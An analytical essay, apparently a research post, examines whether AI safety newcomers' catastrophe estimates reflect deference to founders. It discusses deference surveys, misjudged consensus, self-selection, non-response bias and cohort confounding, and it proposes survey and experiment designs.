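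That is only weak evidence against a strong version of the claim that knowledge causes concern. The texts took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to learn a field. The 87 people left by that stage were split among four texts, or about 22 readers each, so Field could reliably have detected a difference between two texts only if it was at least about one point on the five-point scale. The Harvard event was longer and changed people's views more, but it had no comparison group and its audience was sympathetic.

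The larger AI Impacts survey shows the same link, and its cause is also unclear. On the extinction questions, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little or very little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that thinking more presumably improves people's predictions, but that worried people may also think more.

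The paper also reports a much larger gap between these groups, which is probably an error. In that comparison, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the paper also gives the first group a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The percentages would also put about 1,000 people above 10% in these two groups alone. The entire survey had only about 1,030 such people, so there would be almost none among the roughly 970 respondents who fell between the two groups. The gap between 9% and 5% is more reliable.

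If that gap is right, machine-learning researchers who have thought hard about the subject give moderately higher estimates than those who haven't, but not close to a founder's. The typical estimate from AI researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines is still well below the 25% median among AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026. So either entering the field raises people's estimates more than private reflection does, or the field mainly takes in people whose estimates were already high.

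### When the mix of routes changes

Differences between routes can also look like differences between newcomers and veterans. Suppose the average estimate is 45% among people from online communities and 20% among people from machine learning, and that nobody in either group changes their mind. If 80% of an older cohort came from online communities, its average would be 40%. If only 40% of a newer cohort did, its average would be 30%. The newcomers' average estimate would be 10 points lower than the veterans', even though time in the field had no effect on anyone.

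Those numbers are invented, but the mix of routes has probably changed. Even within LessWrong, Yudkowsky's fiction brings in a smaller share of people than it used to. In the 2023 census, 21.5% of those who had joined in the previous five years had come through his Harry Potter story, and the published totals imply about 38% among longer-standing members. Part of that difference may be because readers who came for the story stayed longer than others. Outside LessWrong, the growth of fellowships and courses has let people enter AI safety without having read Yudkowsky.

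A change in the mix of routes into the field could hide copying, or create what looks like a seniority gap. If newcomers from LessWrong adopt Yudkowsky's estimate but make up a shrinking share of all newcomers, the overall average could fall while the copying continued unchanged. A survey would have to compare newcomers and veterans who came in by the same route. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 100 newcomers and 100 veterans for each route.

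## Whom newcomers defer to and what they think others believe

Even a perfect comparison of newcomers' and veterans' estimates would show only whether they differ, not whether newcomers copied someone. The simplest way to find that out is to ask newcomers whose opinions they rely on. Forum users answered this question in one survey, but about when advanced AI will arrive rather than about catastrophe. In another survey, alignment researchers guessed what their colleagues believed and were wrong on several points.

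### Whom forum users named

In October 2022 Sam Clarke, one of the organisers of the 2020 survey on catastrophe scenarios, asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to name the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level. Respondents could name themselves if they relied on their independent impression. Anyone could answer, and 91 users did.

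Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on timelines. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo (a forecaster then working at OpenAI, who had suggested the survey), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four, or more. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

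Clarke reports ratios rather than counts, but they still limit how many of the 91 respondents could have named Yudkowsky. Each respondent could name Cotra only once, so she had at most 91 mentions. Yudkowsky had no more than half as many, so at most 45 respondents named him. The true number is probably much lower, since it is unlikely that everyone named Cotra.

Clarke also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano made up an Open Philanthropy group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI another. The Open Philanthropy group must have had at least about twice as many mentions as the MIRI group, because Cotra had at least twice as many as Yudkowsky, and Karnofsky and Christiano each had at least about twice as many as MIRI.

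This was six months after "Death with Dignity", when Yudkowsky's pessimism was a major topic on both forums. If people chose whom to follow on catastrophe in the same way, they would mostly copy people whose estimates were well below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, which would not produce a cluster near 90%.

Few respondents seem to have deferred to the field as a whole. Clarke had expected more of them to name Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, or the AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers. The forum users mostly relied on a few people whose reasoning they could read.

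### What the names leave out

The survey covered deference on timelines, and Cotra was an obvious choice because she had written one of the most detailed forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. Respondents who follow her on timelines may sensibly rely on someone else, such as Yudkowsky, for the probability of catastrophe.

The survey also can't separate newcomers from established respondents, so it can't show whether newcomers named Yudkowsky more often. In the LessWrong discussion of *Deference on AI timelines*, a reader asked whether respondents had explained their choices, and suggested asking what year they came to see AI risk as a severe problem. Clarke replied that the survey had asked only for names, and agreed that the year would have been interesting.

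The number of people who named themselves is probably inflated. Clarke suspected that people with views of their own were more likely to respond, partly because having such views is "cool". Another commenter thought that even an anonymous respondent might not want to admit to having no independent view, and suggested that the survey really measured whom people claim to defer to.

One user who had probably answered "inside view" (a forum term for an independent impression) later doubted that answer. At the time, the user had some confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions that came as much from "hanging around a group of people" as from evidence. Cotra's dates and Kokotajlo's much earlier ones had still "trickled down" to the user. This is only one person's account, but it describes a kind of deference that a survey will record as independence if it asks respondents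 to name the people they defer to.

### Deference through an intermediary

Counts of names also leave out indirect deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less frequently named people themselves deferred to Cotra, Yudkowsky or others near the top of the list. Suppose 10 of 100 newcomers name Yudkowsky and another 40 name a mentor, and half of those 40 have a mentor who took an estimate from Yudkowsky. Only 10 people named him, but his estimate has reached 30, and 20 of them may not know it came from him.

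A commenter under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the 2022 post in which Clarke launched the survey, recalled a real chain of this kind. In 2018, more than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and when asked why, they said they had heard it from smart people they trusted. The commenter spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and, ultimately, from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right, so a long chain can pass on a good forecast. But it had also made one person's opinion look like the separate opinions of more than a dozen people.

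The people others defer to most may defer as well. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, so someone who still defers to her on timelines is partly deferring to them.

Clarke mainly worried that people treat every estimate they hear as independent when nearly all may come from the same ten or so people. Listeners then become too confident, and groups of friends converge for no good reason. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) probably had the same problem.

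How far a newcomer should move toward other people's estimates depends on whether those people reached them separately. One commenter proposed combining two people's opinions by multiplying their odds. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and then hears three acquaintances say 70% (7 to 3). Under this rule, the newcomer's estimate should rise to 76% if the three reached their estimates separately, but only to 37% if all three took the figure from one blog post, because it should then be counted only once. The newcomer usually can't tell which is the case.

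### What alignment researchers think their colleagues believe

People can also defer to "the field" without naming anyone, and then it matters whether they know what its members think. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, tested this in early 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 respondents, nearly all recruited through posts on the forums. About 60% had been in the field for less than two years and most were under 30, but 18%, or about 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

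Respondents rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, and later rated how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed with the same statements.

| Topic | What respondents thought | What they expected colleagues to think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Less hopeful |
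| Whether AI progress and alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | Mostly not | Mostly yes |
| Most promising research directions | Testing models and studying their inner workings | The same |

Berg and colleagues designed the comparison partly to look for a "false consensus effect", in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions. On AGI timelines they found something closer to the opposite, as most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought they were unusual in this. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can last a long time because people who think they are in the minority may keep quiet, which makes the supposed majority look larger.

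The respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, and about two-thirds supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development. They mistakenly thought that their colleagues had even less hope of progress than they did and expected to have less time.

Respondents may also have been right about the field but wrong about who answered the survey. Someone asked about "the alignment research community" might picture well-known researchers in Berkeley rather than 125 forum readers, many of them new. In the discussion of AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic who had abandoned the questionnaire as too long expected the sample to be fairly junior and less involved. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Most were therefore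 real researchers, but their views may still have differed from those of the people they pictured.

In a parallel survey by AE Studio, about 250 effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, although they had predicted that the movement would put AI risk first. According to a reader's reply to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents to a broader survey of the movement had put AI risk first. AE Studio attributed the difference to its narrower sample, which included only people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The prediction may therefore have been a fair description of the movement, even though it did not match the sample's own ratings.

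For AGI timelines, a later survey makes this explanation less likely. *Survey of AI safety leaders* reports that only 22% of the 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026 saw at least an even chance of AGI by 2030. So two years later, most of a much more senior group still did not expect AGI within about five years. The survey's definition of AGI required AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, and one respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The share expecting AGI by 2030 would be higher under a narrower definition, but the 2024 respondents probably also overestimated how soon their senior colleagues expected AGI.

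### Following a consensus that few people hold

Newcomers may move their estimates towards the field's view out of modesty, but they can only move towards what they believe that view to be. Suppose a newcomer's independent estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the field's median is 25%, but the newcomer thinks the median is 60%. Moving halfway towards the supposed median gives 40%, while moving halfway towards the actual one would give 22.5%.

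In a survey, newcomers who defer to the field but think its estimates are higher than they are would look partly influenced by Yudkowsky, even if they had never read him. A high average among newcomers could therefore come from a mistake about the field rather than from loyalty to Yudkowsky. Publishing the field's real distribution of estimates would help those who had misjudged it, but would do little for those who think Yudkowsky is right and most of the field is wrong.

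AE Studio's results make such a mistake plausible for catastrophe estimates but don't demonstrate it, because the respondents were predicting views on timelines and progress. The only comparable example about catastrophe itself comes from Bensinger, who also expected his colleagues to be more worried than his 2021 survey found them to be.

Newcomers may be especially prone to this mistake because they learn about the field mainly from what people publish, and a post arguing that everyone will die attracts more attention than one that puts the risk at 15%. Veterans hear more from colleagues who never write about their estimates. If this explains the mistake, newcomers should misjudge the field more than veterans do, and their error should shrink as they get to know more people in it.

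### Splitting the 2024 answers by experience and role

AE Studio's data might be enough to test that prediction. The company published the anonymised answers and its analysis code in *Alignment survey dashboard*, and it recorded how long respondents had worked on alignment and whether they led an organisation. No published analysis appears to compare newcomers' and veterans' predictions about their colleagues. With about 75 respondents who had less than two years' experience and 50 who had more, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or roughly half a point on the five-point scale.

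The data probably don't allow a direct comparison of catastrophe estimates. Neither of the company's reports mentions a question about the probability of catastrophe, and the questions about respondents' views used agreement scales rather than percentages.

The closest published comparison concerns support for a pause in AI development. A reader who used AE Studio's analysis tool found that about 55% of alignment researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not. If the two groups were about the same size, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in fifty. However, the reader chose this question after looking through many for differences between the groups, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The gap is consistent with less established researchers being more worried, but support for a pause is only a rough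 guide to catastrophe estimates.

Among the effective altruists, AE Studio found no cut-off in years of involvement at which newer and longer-standing members differed significantly in how promising they considered work on AI risk. About 65% had been involved for at least two years, so a two-year cut-off compares roughly 90 people with 160. With groups of that size, a large difference would probably have shown up, though these people were recruited from outside technical alignment research.

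The company did find a difference by role. Some leaders of alignment organisations were extremely optimistic by temperament, agreeing with general statements unrelated to AI, such as that they saw the glass as half full. If optimistic people are more likely to start organisations and also tend to think catastrophe less likely, leaders would give lower estimates than newcomers even if experience had no effect.

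### A survey that separates deference from persuasion

A newcomer who has read Yudkowsky's arguments and found them convincing has been persuaded. One who thinks that Yudkowsky is probably right because he has studied the subject for so long is deferring. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, draws the line in the same place. An independent impression can take account of other people's reasons, but not of the mere fact that they hold a belief. A survey could turn this distinction into four questions, using the outcome from the 2026 leaders' survey so that the answers are comparable:

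1. Leaving aside what other people believe, how likely is human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100? Count any argument that you understand and find convincing, whoever made it.
2. How likely is it once you take other people's opinions into account?
3. Which people or groups affected your second answer, and how much did each of them matter?
4. What do you think is the median answer to question 2 among people with at least five years in AI safety?

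The order of the questions matters because people who have just named Yudkowsky may find it harder to set his opinion aside. The first question should also offer "I don't have an independent view" as an ordinary answer, so that people are less embarrassed to give it. In the launch post, Clarke suggested that people say openly when they have no independent view and don't know whom to defer to.

Here is how four newcomers might answer, with invented numbers:

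| Newcomer | Independent impression | Overall view | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments | 90% | 90% | Names few people or none |
| Defers to Yudkowsky | 25% | 70% | Names Yudkowsky |
| Defers to an imagined consensus | 25% | 45% | Guesses a median of 65% |
| Was already very worried on arrival | 90% | 90% | Names few people or none |

Newcomers who were persuaded after entering the field and those who were already worried give identical answers, so the survey would still need to ask what they estimated before they entered. Deference can also lower an estimate, as it did for Geoffrey Hinton, so the average gap between the first two answers could be small despite a lot of deference if some people moved up and others moved down.

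The third question needs to cover how much each person mattered because people use "defer" in different ways. One commenter on Clarke's launch post distinguished adopting someone's probability outright from moving towards it. Another pointed out that people also move away from those they distrust. If a well-known sceptic says that current AI methods can't lead to AGI, some people in AI safety may become surer that those methods can. A survey limited to whom people follow will not record this.

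*Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* shows that the fourth question is practical. Before publishing his 2021 results, Bensinger asked forum readers to answer his two questions themselves and to guess the respondents' means and medians. He thought a sketch of the whole expected distribution would be more informative. A newcomer who expects nearly everyone to say 25% sees the field very differently from one who expects half to say 5% and half to say 45%, though both would guess the same average.

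More recent polls could easily add such a question. In CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a 2026 project, an alignment research group put the same statements to 15 researchers and to forum users because people it had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the field stood. The group plans to compare the answers, which will show how far the researchers and forum users differ. Asking the forum users to guess the researchers' answers could also show whether they knew about the difference.

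The questions still depend on people knowing where their beliefs come from, and a commenter on Clarke's launch post argued that they often don't. When a respected person gives technical reasons for a forecast, listeners may think they have judged the reasons when they have only trusted the person. The speaker may also have left out the best counterarguments. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck (2020) recommends keeping a map of the steps in an argument that one takes on faith. As a partial check, a survey could list the main steps from building advanced AI to catastrophe and ask respondents to mark those they had examined themselves. Someone who reports an independent impression of 90% but has examined only one step out of six is probably deferring more than they realise.

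An experiment would rely less on people's insight into their own beliefs. Organisers could randomly divide newcomers into three groups and ask each for its members' estimates of the risk of catastrophe before and after reading some material. The first group would read an argument for a high risk, without the author's name or probability estimate. The second would see only the name and estimate, and the third would see everything. A change in the first group would be evidence of persuasion, and a change in the second would be evidence of deference. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 36 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups' average changes.

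The organisers could test whether the founders have extra influence by varying whose estimate people see. One of Clarke's commenters proposed a similar study, in which effective altruists would give a probability, see one from an expert, a professor in another field or a layperson, and then answer again. A version for newcomers could use estimates from Yudkowsky and from a little-known researcher with a similar estimate. If newcomers moved their answers equally far towards both estimates, they would be responding to the number or to a stranger's apparent confidence, rather than to Yudkowsky's standing in the field.

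## How sampling and self-selection limit the comparison

An experiment on newcomers can only include people who have already joined the field. A survey includes someone's estimate only if that person joins AI safety, stays in it, receives an invitation and answers the questions. People with some estimates are more likely than others to complete each of these steps. This selection can create a gap between newcomers and established researchers even if nobody has copied a founder's estimate, and it can also hide a real gap.

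### Joining the field

Suppose that 10% of the people who could join AI safety put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and the other 90% put it at 5%. Their average is 9.5%. If the worried people are ten times as likely to join, the average among those who join is

(0.1 × 10 × 50% + 0.9 × 1 × 5%) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 29%.

The median rises even more, from 5% to 50%, because the worried group makes up just over half of those who join. These changes would occur even if nobody in the example had heard of Yudkowsky.

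If every cohort joins in this way, newcomers and veterans will have the same average estimate, though it will differ from that of outsiders. Newcomers and veterans will differ only if something changes between cohorts. For example, if AI safety jobs become better paid and more respectable, worried people might be only three times as likely as others to join. The next cohort's estimates would then average about 16%, 12 points lower than the previous cohort's.

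The views of potential recruits can change too. Grace (2023) reports from AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers that the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Suppose the worried group in the example grew from 3% to 9% of the population, and its members were still ten times as likely to join. The population's average estimate would rise by less than 3 points, from about 6% to 9%, but the average among those joining would rise from 16% to 27%. A small change in the profession they came from would make newcomers look much more worried than veterans.

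The tenfold difference in the example is invented, and it may be too large for machine-learning researchers. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on interviews with 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Gates had the impression that, when discussing whether they would work on alignment, the researchers mainly considered whether there was a project close to their current research and skills. Months later, 15% of those who replied to a follow-up email said the interview had led them to do something new at work, though none of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. If suitable projects matter as much as worry does, self-selection will raise the field's average catastrophe estimate by less than the example suggests.

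### Staying in the field

Imagine 100 people who all join the field with an estimate of 30%. Five years later, 40 of them say 10%, 40 still say 30%, and 20 say 50%. Their average has fallen to 26%, but a survey would find that figure only if all of them were still in the field.

| Who leaves | People remaining | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 26% |
| 30 of the 40 whose estimates fell | 70 | 33% |
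| 15 of the 20 whose estimates rose | 85 | 22% |
| Both of these groups | 55 | 28% |

People who come to think the risk is small have an obvious reason to find other work. If they leave, the remaining veterans will be more worried than newcomers who start with an estimate of 30%, even though experience made the typical member of the veterans' original cohort no more worried and made many members less worried. If the most worried people burn out and leave instead, experience will appear to reduce worry more than it did. If both groups leave, veterans and newcomers differ by only 2 points, and a survey would not show that 60 of the original 100 people changed their minds.

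Nobody knows which kind of departure is more common in AI safety, because the surveys reach people who still work in the field or at least read its forums. Fellowships are well placed to find out. MATS, for example, could use its alumni surveys to collect catastrophe estimates from alumni who left the field.

### Receiving an invitation

Bensinger reached most of his respondents through their employers. So did Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, whose *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes the people they surveyed as "prominent" researchers. Newcomers still looking for their first job in AI safety are unlikely to be reached this way.

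Leaving out those newcomers could hide a large gap. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers work at well-known organisations and give an average estimate of 25%, the same as the veterans there, while the other 80 average 45%. The average for all 100 is 41%, but a survey sent through those organisations would reach only the 20 and find no difference between newcomers and veterans. The organisations may also have hired those 20 partly because they thought like their future colleagues.

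The wording of an invitation can also exclude people. In the discussion of *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger noted that the other survey's organisers had tried to limit it to people who had "taken time to form their own views" on existential risk from AI. This rule helps to collect considered judgements, but it makes the survey a poor way to detect copying, because newcomers who have simply adopted a founder's number should decline to take part if they are honest with themselves.

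Bensinger's rule was that recipients should research long-term AI topics or have done a lot of past work on them. This includes copiers but excludes people who are still training. Employers also applied the rule differently. The representative at FHI deliberately sent the survey to a broad group, and guessed that five to eight of the recipients might not qualify.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. To be eligible, participants needed either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or a peer-reviewed paper. Self-taught newcomers from LessWrong would often have had neither, so Field's results for safety researchers provide little evidence about people who enter by that route.

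Open invitations on forums, like those used by Froolow and AE Studio, reach many newcomers but probably miss established researchers who no longer have time to read forums. Open invitations also make it impossible to calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the post and ignored it.

### Answering the questions

Of the roughly 117 people who received Bensinger's survey, 44 answered, with a mean of 40% on his second question. If the other 73 had all answered 0%, the mean for all 117 would be 15% (44 × 40% ÷ 117). If they had all answered 100%, it would be 77% ((44 × 40% + 73 × 100%) ÷ 117). The median could be anything from 0% to 100%, because most of the recipients didn't answer.

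The same calculation gives wide ranges for other groups:

| Group | Answered | Mean answer | Possible mean for everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Bensinger's recipients | 44 of 117 | 40% | 15–77% |
| MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey | 5 of 17 | 80% | 24–94% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's recipients | 75 of 135 | 23% | 13–57% |

The ends of these ranges are implausible, since 73 safety researchers would not all give the same extreme answer. But smaller differences still matter, because every 10 points between the non-respondents' average and the respondents' moves the mean for all of Bensinger's recipients by about 6 points. If the 73 non-respondents had averaged 25%, the overall mean would be 31%.

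If worried people are more likely to answer in both groups, both averages will be too high, but much of the error may cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The comparison can mislead when worry affects response rates differently in the two groups. Suppose 40% of newcomers and 40% of veterans put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and everyone else puts it at 5%. Newcomers are equally likely to answer whatever they think, but busy veterans are three times as likely to make time for the survey if they are worried. The newcomers' answers will average 23% and the veterans' 35%.

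*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that about 30% of people who received Bensinger's survey in the first two days responded, compared with 28% of those who received it around two weeks later. These rates leave out anyone who didn't name an employer. The early recipients had about twice as long to reply, so most non-respondents probably didn't simply run out of time. Bensinger also noticed that people with high estimates tended to write many more comments. If they were also more willing to answer the survey, his 40% figure is too high.

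Pessimists, too, have reasons to keep quiet. Bensinger suggested in the discussion that someone who calls a risk small but worth worrying about sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it large sounds like a crackpot. Pessimists may also fear causing a panic. Since anonymity reduces both concerns, comparing newcomers' anonymous answers with senior researchers' public statements could make newcomers seem more pessimistic relative to senior researchers than they are.

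A direct way to check for self-selection is to go back to people who didn't answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey about when machines would match human abilities, whose organisers picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Only three did. All three expected such machines earlier than their group's average, so there was no sign that sceptics had been less likely to respond. But three answers are weak evidence, and the other 25 could include the people with the strongest objections. One invited researcher had written, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

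A more successful follow-up would be very useful, even if it were small. If Bensinger had obtained answers from 20 of his 73 non-respondents, chosen at random, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for the overall mean would have been about 16 points wide. Without any follow-up, the overall mean could lie anywhere in a 62-point range.

### The dispute over AI Impacts' response rate

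The most public argument about non-response concerns AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, to which about 15% of those contacted responded. Several critics explained their objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions raised human extinction without saying how it would happen.

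Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that junior people, who get less email and are keener to have their voices heard, would be more likely to respond. She seems to have been right. AI Impacts looked up public details of respondents and non-respondents and found that those with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher.

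Dietterich's refusal is a bigger problem for the survey than Mitchell's because he declined because of its content. If many sceptics did the same, the remaining answers would overstate the field's concern.

Katja Grace doubts that many people took part out of concern about AI risk. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most people were offered $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and the response rate hardly changed. The median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% even among people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI.

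Grace estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich apparently did. That implies roughly 490 people, in addition to the 2,778 who responded. Even if all 490 would have given an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, including them would lower the mean for that question only from 9% to just under 8%, and the median to just below 5%. About 15,000 others never saw the questions. Their views could have affected whether they took part only if they guessed the survey's topic, perhaps from Grace's name or from links to earlier surveys.

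The argument continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. One commenter said that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about bias, and that leading medical journals expect at least 60%. The commenter proposed offering more money to a smaller random sample. Grace replied that she had tried offering $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had responded.

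About 40% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. Paul Christiano argued that for the true share to be 20%, concerned researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as the rest. He found that implausible for a survey presented as being about AI progress. He thought a factor of about 1.5 was more realistic, similar to the difference between junior and senior authors. The true share could then be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

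Christiano's approach is better than a fixed threshold, because a response rate alone doesn't determine the bias. The error in a mean is the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the difference between their average and the respondents'. A survey with a 15% response rate and a 2-point difference is off by 1.7 points, whereas one with a 60% response rate and a 10-point difference is off by 4.

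The defence is convincing for AI Impacts' main claim, that the typical machine-learning researcher doesn't consider the risk negligible, but much weaker for the comparison by seniority. In that survey, about 61% of newer researchers and 48% of the most experienced gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose the true share was 50% in both groups, and that concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones in the newer group, but equally likely in the experienced group. The survey would then have found 60% and 50%, so a bias that Christiano considers realistic could explain most of the gap.

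Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. In 2024 she gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, like drawing attention to long-term risks and away from other problems.

### Years in the field, year of entry and date of asking

Even if everyone answered, a single survey could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of joining in a particular year. Everyone in the survey shares the same survey date, so the year they joined determines their years in the field. If the estimates of people who joined in 2018 average 20% and those of people who joined in 2025 average 34%, experience may have lowered the first group's estimates, or they may have been lower from the start.

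A second survey two years later helps less than one might hope. Suppose it gave these averages:

| Year of entry | Asked in 2026 | Asked in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20% | 20% |
| 2025 | 34% | 34% |
| 2027 | Not yet in the field | 38% |

At least two explanations fit these numbers equally well. People's estimates could stay the same after they join, with each year's entrants 2 points more worried than the last. Alternatively, each year of experience could lower a person's estimate by 2 points while each year's news raises everyone's by 2. Surveying the same groups again in 2030 wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a person's years of experience would still equal the survey year minus the year they joined.

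Researchers can only separate the effects of experience, intake year and news by using assumptions or information from outside the survey data. If a fellowship recruited and selected people in the same way in two consecutive years, researchers might assume that the two intakes were alike. If the later intake then arrived with higher estimates, news from the intervening year would be the likely cause. Sudden events also help, since a jump in veterans' estimates within two weeks of a major AI release can hardly be due to two more weeks of experience.

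### Studies that follow the same people

Surveying the same people again at least ensures that a change in the average doesn't come from a change in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found no significant difference between the forecasts of human-level AI given by samples of machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2019. But the 49 people who answered the same question both times gave later dates in 2019.

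An average can also stay stable while many people change their estimates in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked 264 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) to predict AI's impact on society by 2040, twice, nine months apart. The scale put credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, but 15% of participants raised their prediction by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The scale measures AI's importance rather than its danger, so participants could raise their predictions without becoming more worried about catastrophe.

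The best evidence on catastrophe itself comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, but the participants had not converged after months of debate.

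The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers, and finds essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate forecasters had tended to hold one view of the risk, veterans who moved towards that view could plausibly have been learning something. Without such a correlation, a move in either direction may be only a change of opinion.

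In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with the 22 worried and sceptical people whose estimates Karger discussed in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the participants read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

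In odds, the sceptics' estimate rose by about a fifth, a larger change than it first appears, and the worried group's fell by a quarter. Not all of this change came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said one reason was that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The release of a more powerful AI system had indirectly made them less worried, so the date of a survey can affect estimates in unexpected ways.

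The organisers chose these 22 people for their strong disagreement, which made the study a hard test of persuasion. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community suggested the worried participants, all of whom were experts. Newcomers with less settled views might change their views much more, as the least informed people at the Harvard lecture did.

Studies like these also have a non-response problem, because people drop out between rounds. Kestin and Soares had about 180 people at that lecture, of whom 129 answered beforehand. Forty of those 129 did not answer afterwards, and they may have included people who disliked the talk and left early. The average rise among the 89 who answered both times was about 6 points. If the missing 40 hadn't changed their minds, the average rise for all 129 would have been about 4 points.

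Far fewer people dropped out of Gates's study. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 researchers and 82 replied, some after reminders. Of those, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Whatever the other four would have answered, the figure for all 86 would be between 49% and 53%. But some people may have said yes out of politeness to someone they had met, and we can't tell from a yes whether they became more or less worried.

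Neither the researchers' sympathy for arguments about AI risk nor their expectations of when AGI would arrive predicted who would report a lasting effect. There was weak evidence that people new to AI safety were more likely to report one, which would fit the Harvard result. Gates did not ask for probabilities, so the follow-up can't show how many percentage points anyone's estimate moved. But the 95% reply rate suggests that a fellowship that interviewed its applicants could expect most of them, including those who never entered the field, to answer again months later.
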